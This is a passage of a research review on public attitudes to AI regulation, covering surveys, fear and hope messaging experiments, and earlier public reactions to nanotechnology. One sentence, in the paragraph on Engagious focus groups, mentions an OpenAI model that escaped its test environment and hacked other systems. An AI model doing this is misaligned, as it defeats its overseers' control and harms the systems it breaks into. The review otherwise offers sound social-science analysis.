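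A much larger and more recent survey also links perceived risk to support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, Britain, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States in December 2025. Average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 7, and above the midpoint in every country. People who saw AI as a risk agreed more than those who saw it as an opportunity. Agreement was also higher among people who correctly answered three factual questions about AI, which suggests that support for regulation doesn't depend on ignorance of the technology.

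Participants also compared nine pairs of imaginary regulations for AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each regulation aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation if it aimed to protect safety rather than promote innovation. This preference appeared in all seven countries, though in China it was small enough that it could be due to chance.

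The preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as a risk, thought its consequences were unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly. Unpredictability resembles the "unknown" dimension of the psychometric paradigm, which had almost no relation to how risky Italian workers thought generative AI was. People may want caution about something unpredictable without being sure that it is dangerous. But Lundgren and Tallberg analysed each belief separately, so perceived risk may explain some of the link between unpredictability and the preference for safety.

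We can learn little about ambivalent people from this study. It measured risk with one question, on a scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", so its midpoint, like Pew's middle answer, mixes ambivalent people with indifferent ones. When Lundgren and Tallberg compared how people with different views of AI chose between regulations, they left out everyone at the midpoint. This makes the two ends easier to compare, but it probably excludes many people with mixed feelings.

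Fear also seems a poor predictor of which countries want regulation most. In the 20-country study of AI in six occupations, people in India and the United States were among the most afraid and people in China among the least. Yet average support for regulating AI was 5.59 in China, 5.40 in the United States and 4.77 in India. Three countries are too few to establish a pattern, and people in different countries use rating scales differently. Still, unusually high fear is unlikely to explain why Chinese respondents favour regulation.

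### Trust in governments and companies

In Bullock and colleagues' survey, trust in government had almost no correlation with support for slowing AI development (−.05) or banning it (−.01). But among people with the same level of trust in AI and its makers, those who trusted the government more supported slowdowns and bans more. People who trust the government also tend to trust AI and AI companies, and people with more of those kinds of trust tend to support slowdowns and bans less.

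Only one of the three questions in the researchers' measure of trust in government is about how much people trust governments. The other two are about whether governments have the power to regulate AI and enforce the rules, which is closer to perceived efficacy, the belief that a remedy would work. When Bullock and colleagues used the trust question alone, its coefficient fell to .08 for both policies, so believing that the government can regulate AI may matter more than trusting it in general.

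This could help explain why Lundgren and Tallberg found no relation between trust in government and support for regulation. They asked about confidence in the national government, but not about confidence in its ability to control AI. They also asked whether AI requires regulation, which someone might accept while doubting that the present government would do it well. Trust did matter when people chose who should write the rules. People who trusted government more had a stronger preference for government rules over rules written by technology firms, while that preference was weaker among people who trusted technology firms more.

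Trust may also account for some of the German results. According to *Conditional Values* (2026), earlier research with the same attitude scale found that positive attitudes toward AI were associated with general trust, and negative attitudes with distrust of corporations. Some people with high negative scores may want stricter rules because they distrust the companies that make AI, even if the technology doesn't frighten them. The coefficient of .24 would then overstate fear's role.

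### Interest in AI and fear of losing control

A German telephone survey from June 2023 asked how interested people were in information about AI, which is closer to measuring curiosity. About 40 percent also strongly agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable, and another 30 percent somewhat agreed, though "I fear" can express an expectation as much as an emotion.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed the answers of about 1,500 people with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect survey answers that help predict one another. Each answer has a table of probabilities that depends on the answers pointing to it. A computer found most of the arrows, but the researchers ruled out some directions in advance, such as an arrow from opinions about AI to a person's age. The arrows do not prove that one answer causes another.

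People who were interested in AI were about as likely to want legal requirements for it as people who were not, but they viewed the technology more favorably. Among very interested people, 51 percent saw AI as an opportunity and 25 percent saw it as a risk. Among people with no interest, 21 percent saw it as an opportunity and 66 percent as a risk. Interested people also seemed more likely to have mixed feelings, since 28 percent of the strongly interested answered "both", compared with 13 percent of the uninterested.

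Fear of losing control of AI was related to support for regulation indirectly, through people's opinion of the European Union's planned AI rules. Among those who strongly agreed that they feared uncontrollable AI, 48 percent thought the rules were not strict enough, compared with 17 percent of those who strongly disagreed. Among people who thought the rules were not strict enough, 93 percent wanted legal requirements for AI, compared with 73 percent of those who thought the rules were too strict.

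The combined effect is tiny. When the network's probabilities are followed from one step to the next, support for legal requirements rises from about 88 percent among the least fearful to about 91 percent among the most fearful. The main reason is that 90 percent of all respondents supported them, which leaves little variation for fear or interest to explain. Fear predicted whether people wanted stricter rules much better than it predicted whether they wanted rules at all.

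Cremaschi and colleagues make these links sound stronger. They report that fear of uncontrollable AI explains 87.7 percent of the variance in opinions of the EU rules, and that those opinions explain 32.9 percent of the variance in support for legal requirements. These figures appear to be shares of the variance the network can predict, rather than of the total variance among people. Calculated the usual way from their published probabilities, fear explains about 9 percent of the variance in whether a person thought the rules too weak, and opinions of the rules explain less than 5 percent of the variance in support.

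The researchers also built separate networks for people who saw AI as a risk and people who saw it as an opportunity. Voting intention was directly linked to support for regulation only among those who saw a risk. Worry might make regulation a more political question. But the 21 percent of people who answered "both" are in both networks, so the comparison doesn't show how people with mixed feelings differ from everyone else.

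### Do enthusiastic users want fewer rules?

Fascination with AI does not seem to reduce support for regulation much. In the summer of 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 Americans about government regulation of AI. The share who said there was too little was 71 percent among non-users, 70 percent among light users and 63 percent among heavy users, even though heavy users had been about twice as likely as non-users to be positive about AI in the centre's previous survey.

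AI use is a rough proxy for fascination, because many people use AI out of necessity. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a survey of 5,154 American adults also from the summer of 2026, nearly a third of employed people said their job required it. Daily users were about as likely as the general public to be worried about AI (48 versus 50 percent). Of all respondents, 59 percent wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, and 25 percent wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.

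The Rutgers survey also shows that people can be confident in AI and still want it strictly regulated. In late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, this had reversed to 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans. Republicans were slightly less likely than Democrats to want strict regulation (57 against 62 percent), but this gap was less than half as wide as the gap in confidence. Some Republicans must have been both confident in AI and in favor of strict regulation, since the two shares add up to more than 100 percent.

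### Testing rules compared with bans

So far, "regulation" has covered everything from unspecified legal requirements to a worldwide ban. We might expect fascination with AI to lower support for pauses, slowdowns and bans, but not for milder rules such as labelling or safety testing, which would let fascinated people keep using AI.

Support for the milder rules is so broad that most people who are excited about AI must share it. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89 percent of American adults want independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and just as many want companies to disclose safety test results. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 35 percent were excited about AI. Even if all 11 percent who didn't back independent review were excited, more than two-thirds of excited Americans (24 of the 35 percent) would still favour it.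 In the Rutgers survey, about three-quarters of people also wanted employers, companies and schools to say when AI evaluates someone, and fewer than 6 percent disagreed.

The same reasoning can't show whether excited people support a pause. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64 percent of adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. The other 36 percent could include nearly every excited person or very few of them. The institute campaigns for such restrictions, and mentioning proof of safety makes a pause sound more attractive, so support might be lower with different wording.

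The coefficients point weakly in the expected direction. Positive attitudes had coefficients of −.09 and .02 for stricter regulation in Germany, while trust in AI had coefficients of −.18 and −.16 for slowdowns and bans in the United States. But liking AI isn't the same as trusting it, and the two countries may differ for other reasons. Bullock and colleagues compared a milder policy, slowing AI down, with a ban, and trust lowered support for both by about the same amount. However, an enthusiast could dislike a slowdown nearly as much as a ban. None of these studies both measured fascination and asked the same people about testing rules and bans.

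Support for bans also depends on the alternatives offered. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates AI regulation, describes a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely American voters. When the alternative was to build a local data centre with no AI rules, 57 percent preferred to ban it. When the alternative was to build it under safety standards, support for the identically worded ban fell to 38 percent. In all six questions that paired required safeguards with another option, including a ban on more powerful systems, more voters chose the safeguards. Some people may therefore support a ban in a survey because it is the only protection offered, and would accept safety standards instead.

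## What happens when messages stir fear, hope or both?

Surveys by Bullock and colleagues, among others, link perceived risk with support for regulation. To test the effect of alarming people, researchers randomly assign them different messages about AI and compare their views afterwards. Alarming messages usually raise support for government action, though not by much. The effect of hopeful messages seems to depend on what the hope is about. Praise for AI leaves support for regulation unchanged or lowers it slightly, while optimism about keeping AI safe can raise it.

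Most of these experiments randomise the messages people read but not the feelings those messages stir. A frightening article also contains facts and arguments, and readers may respond to those without being frightened. Some researchers ask people how they felt while reading, which helps, but those who felt afraid may differ in other ways from those who read the same words calmly.

### How fear appeals are meant to work

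A fear appeal is a message that tries to change what people do by describing a danger. Most of the research is about health messages, such as warnings to smokers about lung cancer. The best-known theory is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. According to this model, people first judge how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they then judge whether the recommended remedy works and whether they could carry it out.

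When a message frightens people, those who believe in the remedy it offers act on the danger, for example by giving up smoking, while the rest manage their fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the message is exaggerated.

The theory therefore predicts an interaction between fear and a policy's perceived efficacy. Suppose the interaction is .20, and a one-standard-deviation increase in fear raises support for the policy by .10 standard deviations among people with average perceived efficacy. The same increase in fear would then raise support by .30 among people one standard deviation above average in perceived efficacy and lower it by .10 among people one standard deviation below.

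The evidence that efficacy statements strengthen fear appeals is better than the evidence that fear appeals backfire without them. These statements assure people that they can take the recommended action or that it will work. Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples in a 2015 meta-analysis and found that fear appeals worked on average and worked better with an efficacy statement. They identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

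The theory also does not fit AI regulation neatly. Smokers have to give up cigarettes themselves, but citizens who support an AI law leave most of the work to officials, so efficacy mainly means that the law would work. Experiments can also easily miss avoidance, because to be paid, participants have to keep answering questions about a subject they might otherwise ignore.

### The Oxford experiment

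A master's student at the University of Oxford ran the most relevant experiment. It most likely took place in the summer of 2023, since the student copied questions from polls published that year. The student randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read an article, and the fourth was a control group.

All three articles said that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if bad actors misused them or if they got out of control. The fear article covered only the risks. The hope article was more optimistic and described promising efforts to reduce those risks. The mixed article began with fear and moved on to hope. Participants then reported what they had felt while reading and answered questions about risk and policy.

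| Outcome | Effect of the articles | Part played by feelings and beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Fear article raised it most, then mixed, then hope | Fear raised it, but readers found the fear article less credible, which held it back |
| Support for a federal AI agency | All three raised it, with no significant difference among them | Fear predicted more support; perceived efficacy and credibility explained part of the hope article's effect |
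| Support for a six-month pause | Fear article raised it most | Fear went with more support, hope with less |
| Intention to read or talk about AI risk | Fear and hope articles raised it slightly | Both feelings went with stronger intentions |

The fear article worked partly by convincing people who had seen almost no danger. The share who called the risk to human existence "extremely low" fell to a third of the control group's level, while the share who called it "extremely high" rose from 2 to 9 percent.

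The agency in the regulation question would oversee AI much as the US Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines. Average support for it was highest among people who had read the hope article, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Those readers were less afraid, but they also thought regulation would be more effective, which seems to have offset their lower fear.

Hope was associated with less support for a pause. This makes sense if people see a pause as an emergency measure, because someone who has just read that researchers are making progress has less reason to want one. But they might see a regulator as a reason for hope.

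The results only partly support the theory of fear appeals. The theory suggests that the mixed article should have done best, because it combined a threat with reasons to think people could deal with it. But it raised support for an agency about as much as the other articles did, and the fear article, which offered no such reassurance, raised support for a pause the most. However, the survey questions themselves included proposed remedies, so even readers of the fear article saw one when they answered.

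These findings call for caution because they come from a dissertation written over one summer, and its author says that it tested too many things without firm hypotheses. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 300 people, so the study could easily have missed a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two articles. Each emotion had only one article, and the articles differed in more than emotional tone. For example, the hope article described safety work, which could raise perceived efficacy without making anyone feel hopeful.

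A stronger design would vary fear and hope separately. Some readers would get a frightening account of AI and others a mild one, and half of each group would also read evidence that regulation works. The researchers could then directly estimate how much that evidence changes the effect of the frightening account. Ideally, they would use several versions of each text.

### Messages about AI's benefits

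The hopeful article in the Oxford experiment was about making AI safe, and hope about safety is different from excitement about AI. Other experiments have used messages about what AI can do for people, which come closer to fascination.

A May 2024 experiment with about 3,000 Americans used two mock news articles of roughly 400 words each. Both covered the same topics, including health care, jobs, public safety and education, but one described AI's benefits and the other its risks, such as surveillance and students who no longer learn to write. A control group read only a short definition of AI.

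The article about risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on their lives by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, and the article about benefits raised them by 0.40. The effects on policy views were smaller. Readers of the risk article rated federal regulation 0.21 points more important than the control group did. They also agreed 0.31 points more strongly that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI. The researchers had predicted that the benefits article would make regulation seem less important, but they found no such effect.

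The survey ended early for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to skip, so it probably kept more careless respondents, which makes these comparisons less reliable.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested how messages about AI's environmental effects changed support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies among 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI reduces energy use, others read that its electricity consumption rivals that of countries, and a control group read neither. Participants rated their support from −100 to 100, and the control group averaged about 42. The negative message raised support by 5.4 points. The positive message lowered it by 4.2, but that drop could be due to chance.

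The negative message also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity in general by 10.5 points, while the positive message made no clear difference to them. This resembles the affect heuristic, since news about electricity bills gives people little reason to change their view of AI's other effects. But some readers may have counted environmental damage as harm to humanity.

The largest of these experiments was about the economy. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Each participant read either one of three statements by a fictional politician about automation and AI, or no statement. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic one, he or she predicted fewer jobs and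 worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain, described both possibilities and promised both kinds of policy.

In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The table compares how the messages in all four experiments changed support for government action.

| Experiment | Alarming message | Hopeful or positive message | Both |
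|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, support for a federal agency | Raised | Raised | Raised |
| Mock news articles, importance of regulation (1–7) | +0.21 | No significant change | Not tested |
| Brodeur and colleagues, environmental regulation (−100 to 100) | +5.4 | −4.2 (could be chance) | Not tested |
| Battiston and colleagues, share wanting intervention | +6.7 percentage points | −2.6 percentage points | +4.0 percentage points |

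The Oxford hope article is the only positive message in the table that raised support, and the only one about reducing AI's dangers. The experiments differ in many other ways, including their questions, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the survey evidence that liking AI makes little difference to support for regulation.

"Intervention" in the last row also covers more than regulation, since politicians can intervene by subsidising AI. When Battiston and colleagues asked about specific policies, all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for constraints on large technology companies, though the evidence was borderline.

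### Does hope cancel out fear?

The balanced statement raised demand for intervention by 4.0 percentage points. If the effects of the good news and the bad news simply added up, the increase would have been about 4.1 points (6.7 − 2.6). The result therefore gives little sign that fear and fascination together have an effect beyond the sum of their separate effects.

This match is striking but less precise than it looks. Judging by the published significance levels, the interaction has a margin of error of three to four points. The balanced statement also had no more paragraphs than the others, so it may have contained less of each message. If it contained half of each, simple addition would predict an increase of only about two points, and the bad news would have had a disproportionate effect. The experiment also tested combinations of messages, which may not produce the same mix of feelings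 in every reader.

The pessimistic statement had more effect on people who already thought well of automation and AI, and the optimistic statement on those who thought badly of them. This could mean that fascination makes warnings more persuasive, which would be a positive interaction between fear and fascination. A simpler explanation is that enthusiasts had heard fewer of the warnings or had more room to become pessimistic.

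The balanced statement made people more likely to want intervention but less likely to say they would act to get it. Participants could say whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, which were optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, like the statements. In the control group, 45 percent were willing to sign one. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement lowered willingness by about three percentage points. Only about 3 percent of the whole sample went on to sign, and just over half of those chose the balanced petition.

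*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports a similar gap, with no correlation between how much AI-written messages changed people's attitudes and how much they changed their behaviour. Most experiments on AI risk measure only attitudes, so they provide little evidence about who would write to a politician or change their vote.

Describing a good and a bad future together might also make the good one seem less achievable. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), an experiment on climate change with American parents, tentatively raises this possibility. If hope increases support for regulation by convincing people that regulation can work, a mixed message could weaken that effect. However, the Oxford experiment found no sign that its mixed article lowered support for an agency.

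### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics object to frightening messages about advanced AI because they think talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in total. The University of Zurich drew on this research when it reported that people worry more about immediate harms than about extinction.

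The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

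The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The next table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms. The p-values account for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Below .01 |
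| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | .22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | .56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | .37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | .71 |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | .051 |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | .67 |

Six of the seven changes are positive, though they should be negative if extinction warnings distracted people. The one negative change, in the second experiment, came close to significance but did not recur in the larger third experiment. The clearest result came from the first experiment, where people who read about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm as well.

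These ratings measure how serious people think the harms are, and a person can rate every danger highly. The critics are partly concerned about scarce resources, such as front pages and parliamentary time, where attention to one problem can displace another. Hoes and Gilardi show that extinction headlines don't make readers take present harms less seriously, but newspapers and governments could still neglect those harms.

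Trippenbach and colleagues, who argue that extinction warnings fail to mobilise people, tested short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Respondents answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

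This method ranks messages against one another but doesn't show whether any of them changed a reader's mind. A message can finish last and still persuade people, as the extinction headlines did. With only three messages per theme, one badly written message can pull down the theme's average. Mental health, for example, scored much lower because of a single line about AI as a therapist. Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigns, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the study, though it doesn't invalidate the results.

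Campaigners may be able to talk about both current harms and catastrophe. The consultancy Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal Americans in July and August 2026, in which participants used dials to react to messages as they heard them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and then turning to catastrophe. Small groups without a control can't show that this order works better than another, but it might help people connect extinction warnings with their own lives.

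### Vivid stories

Telling a story about one person is another way to make a distant danger feel real. In one experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about an AI risk: biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one that followed a single victim and one that gave statistics about the scale of the problem.

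Every story raised concern about AI risks, but those about individual victims raised it more. Readers also found these stories more vivid, and with vividness and perceived control taken into account, the remaining difference between the two versions was close to zero (b = −.02). The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was also the only one set in a hypothetical future, so a danger can be vivid even if it hasn't happened yet.

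The stories did not cover loss of control over AI, which is harder to convey through one victim. The experiment also measured concern, not support for regulation, and other research suggests that concern does not reliably lead to such support.

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives after an imagined event. In one experiment, participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In another, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. Compared with reading an expert's story on the same issue, writing their own made the problem feel closer about equally in both experiments (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations). But it raised policy support by 0.54 standard deviations for satellite security and only 0.16 for science funding.

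Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that satellite security is the less polarising issue. They used better measures of policy support in the second experiment, because answers to two questions in the first had barely changed, so some of the difference between the experiments may come from the questions. The effects on closeness and policy support tended to be larger among people who knew little about the issue. In the science experiment, writing the story had almost no effect on the policy views of people already familiar with the subject.

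### A public event at Harvard

Familiarity also mattered at a public event about extinction from AI, held at Harvard University in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

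About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most (54) didn't change their estimate, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent.

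Of the 15 attendees who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, but two people are too few to show that the event reassured experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading articles on AI safety, but this change was also too small to distinguish from chance.

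The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about the end of humanity, and its estimates were very high before anyone spoke. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that used a similar question, the median was 5 percent. The Harvard survey had no control group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker whose arguments it tested. People who have just applauded a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior familiarity only after the event, when persuaded listeners might have realised how little they had known.

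Attendees became more pessimistic and more confident in their estimates. We would expect this if they had found the arguments convincing, but fear could produce the same result, and the survey had no question about whether the event frightened them.

### Changing feelings without talking about the policy

Researchers can separate the effect of an emotion from that of an argument by stirring the emotion with material unrelated to the policy in question. Algan, Davoine and colleagues did this with 3,800 Americans in November 2024 (*Emotions and Policy Views*, 2025). Some participants watched calm landscapes with peaceful music. Others watched a video that showed people trapped by wildfires in California and blamed corruption and corporate greed. Participants then answered questions about trade, immigration, taxes and other issues.

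The wildfire video raised support for trade protection, income redistribution and immigration restrictions. The landscapes made people more joyful and calm but hardly changed their policy preferences. If messages about AI work the same way, pleasant feelings should affect views on regulation less than unpleasant ones, much as the surveys suggest. But peaceful scenery doesn't produce fascination. Someone who has watched a machine do something astonishing is probably excited, and excitement may affect policy preferences differently than calm does.

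The wildfire video caused more anger than fear, so Algan and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the two emotions. One video showed people trapped by fire. Another also explained that an electricity company had failed to replace worn-out equipment and that the government had favoured corporations. The second video raised support for climate policies and willingness to change personal habits. The first, which mainly caused fear, had no significant effect on either.

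The angry version also told viewers that someone could have prevented the fire, which implies that better rules might prevent the next one. It may have succeeded partly by increasing perceived efficacy, although the researchers attribute its success to anger. The paper is still an incomplete draft. The videos in this experiment were also about the same subject as the policies, unlike those in the first experiment.

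Research on fear of AI can be hard to interpret because many warnings about AI also contain an accusation, usually against the companies racing to build it. If such a warning increases support for regulation, the cause may be anger at the companies more than fear of AI. The Oxford experiment measured only fearful and hopeful emotions, so it can't rule out this explanation.

### Does feeling dread make people feel helpless?

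People tend to want strict regulation of hazards that rate high on dread risk, a psychometric dimension that includes the judgment that a hazard is uncontrollable. This makes sense if "uncontrollable" means that the people exposed can't control the hazard. Airline passengers, for example, can't fly the plane themselves, so they have good reason to want strict rules for airlines. But a person who feels dread may also believe that nobody can prevent the harm, in which case a new law would seem pointless.

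A British survey of 418 people about climate change gives some support to this idea. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they felt each of ten emotions at that moment, including fear, dread, worry and helplessness. With the other emotions and gender held fixed, people who felt more fear supported climate policies more (β = .20), while people who felt more dread supported them less (β = −.24). The researchers suggest that dread may be an intense form of fear. Early research on fear appeals indicated that moderate fear changes behaviour more than very weak or very strong fear. The later theory attributes the failure of very strong fear to people defending themselves against the message when they see no remedy.

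But the survey's figures are evidence against helplessness as the explanation. The analysis held helplessness fixed, so the link between dread and lower support can't be due to differences in how helpless people said they felt. Helplessness itself had a slightly positive coefficient (.11), which could be chance. The analysis also held fear fixed, so the dread coefficient compares people who were equally afraid but rated their dread differently. It's hard to say what that difference consists of.

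The opposite signs may also be due to chance. The researchers estimated 30 coefficients, for ten emotions and three outcomes, and three were significant at the 5 percent level. If the tests were independent and no emotion had any effect, three or more significant results would occur about one time in five. Coefficients for closely related feelings such as fear and dread are especially likely to be unstable when both are included in the same analysis. Taken literally, the estimates imply that someone one standard deviation above average on both feelings would support climate policies about as much as someone average on both (.20 − .24 = −.04).

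The survey also didn't measure dread of climate change. Participants rated their general mood at the end, after answering questions about climate policy and doing a deliberately tedious number task that earned donated trees, so any dread they reported might have been about an exam or an illness. These results can't show what dread of AI would do. In the Oxford experiment, the most frightening article still raised support for both an agency and a pause, so if it made some readers feel helpless, that wasn't enough to reverse the average effect.

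## How did the public respond to nanotechnology?

Most people knew little about nanotechnology and mildly approved of it, although many researchers had expected a backlash. Nanotechnology is the making and control of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. A nanometre is about 1/80,000 of the width of a human hair. Familiar substances can gain new chemical or electrical properties when their particles are smaller than about 100 nanometres. Promoters promised better medicines, cleaner energy and faster computers. *Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions and Communication* (Pidgeon, Harthorn and Satterfield, 2011) reports that the US government had put over $14 billion into its national programme since 2000.

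The technology also had a doomsday story, called "grey goo". In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler described machines small enough to build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If they ran out of control, they might turn everything around them into more machines. The computer scientist Bill Joy revived the warning in 2000. Grey goo would be uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, like the most dreaded hazards, but it doesn't seem to have frightened many people. In a 2007 study, Scheufele and colleagues asked Americans about several possible risks of nanotechnology, and tiny robots came last. About one in ten members of the public and one in twenty nanotechnology researchers thought they were a risk, according to the NSF, the US science funding agency.

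### What people knew, hoped and feared

*Public perceptions about nanotechnology* (Cobb and Macoubrie, 2004) reported the first national American survey on the subject, conducted by telephone with 1,536 adults in the spring of 2004. Of those surveyed, 52 percent had heard nothing about nanotechnology, and 80 percent were not worried about it. Asked to choose the most important potential benefit, 57 percent chose better medical treatment. But more than 60 percent had little trust in business leaders to protect people from the risks. *The slings and arrows of communication on nanotechnology* (Simons, Zimmer and colleagues, 2009) compared the survey's results with later ones from Germany and Australia.

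These opinions changed easily. In the same survey, Cobb gave each participant one of ten descriptions of nanotechnology. The descriptions that covered only risks or only benefits changed how people judged the balance between the two.

Multimedia Research's *Nanotechnology and the Public* summarises another telephone survey, of 706 Americans, which two papers analysed in 2005. In *The public and nanotechnology*, Scheufele and Lewenstein concluded that people form opinions even without relevant scientific information. Lee, Scheufele and Lewenstein studied how knowledge and feeling work together. According to Besley's *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology* (2010), they found that trust in scientists was an important predictor of people's views, and that general knowledge of science mattered more than knowledge of nanotechnology.

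In 2009, Satterfield and colleagues pooled 22 surveys from North America, Europe and Japan. Just over half of the participants knew "nothing at all" about nanotechnology, with a range of 25 to 71 percent across surveys. People who saw more benefit than risk outnumbered those who saw more risk by three to one, but an average of 44 percent were unsure. If the other 56 percent split three to one, about 42 percent of all respondents thought the benefits were greater, so the ratio alone overstates the public's enthusiasm.

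Some of the unsure people could be persuaded in either direction. In 2008, Hart Research Associates asked about 1,000 Americans for their first impression of nanotechnology, told them about possible risks and benefits, and asked again.

| Opinion | First impression | After information |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh risks | 20% | 30% |
| Benefits and risks about equal | 25% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 7% | 23% |
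| Not sure | 48% | 9% |

The group that saw more risk than benefit more than tripled, while the group that saw more benefit than risk grew by half. The ratio in the early surveys was therefore favourable partly because people had not heard of any risks.

### Was the public fascinated?

Simons and colleagues argue that Germans' positive attitudes rested on "hope and fascination" rather than knowledge. Their project began with in-depth interviews and group discussions involving 50 people. Few participants could explain how nanotechnology works, but this did not scare them and could make them more interested. They thought of shrinking phones and self-cleaning surfaces, and hardly anyone described a frightening image.

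In the survey of 1,000 Germans that followed, 77 percent felt good or very good about nanotechnology, but the question had no neutral answer. An American survey with almost the same question included a neutral option, and its results were very different.

| How do you feel about nanotechnology? | United States, 2006 | Germany, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Very good | 3% | 7% |
| Good | 8% | 70% |
| Neither good nor bad | 78% | Not offered |
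| Bad | 5% | 21% |
| Very bad | 2% | 1% |

The two countries may differ, but it's hard to believe that seven times as many Germans as Americans felt warmly about the same obscure technology. Many of the Germans who said "good" probably had no strong feeling and chose the more agreeable answer. Australian surveys came closer to measuring fascination because they offered "excited" as an answer. The share who chose it rose from 14 percent in 2005 to 21 percent in 2008, but about two-thirds chose "hopeful" each time. Only 9 percent said they were concerned or alarmed in 2008, yet about two-thirds agreed with a separate statement that they were concerned about unknown risks. As with AI, people can have mixed feelings that a question allowing only one answer doesn't record.

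The American figures come from a December 2006 survey of about 1,850 people. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues used it in *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* to test how strongly feeling shapes opinion. The best predictor in the survey of whether people thought nanotechnology's risks outweighed its benefits was how good or bad it made them feel. Knowledge, trust in government, demographics, politics and other attitudes together explained 18 percent of the variance in that judgment. Adding the question about feeling raised this to 29 percent.

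Kahan and colleagues conclude that people's views came from quick, visceral reactions. That is hard to reconcile with the 78 percent who felt neither good nor bad about nanotechnology, because 89 percent of the people who received only a basic description still judged either the risks or the benefits to be greater. For most of them, any gut reaction was too faint to report. Among people who did have a feeling, the result fits the affect heuristic, but as in the AI surveys, it can't show that the feeling came before the judgment.

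### Sunscreen, skis and ammunition

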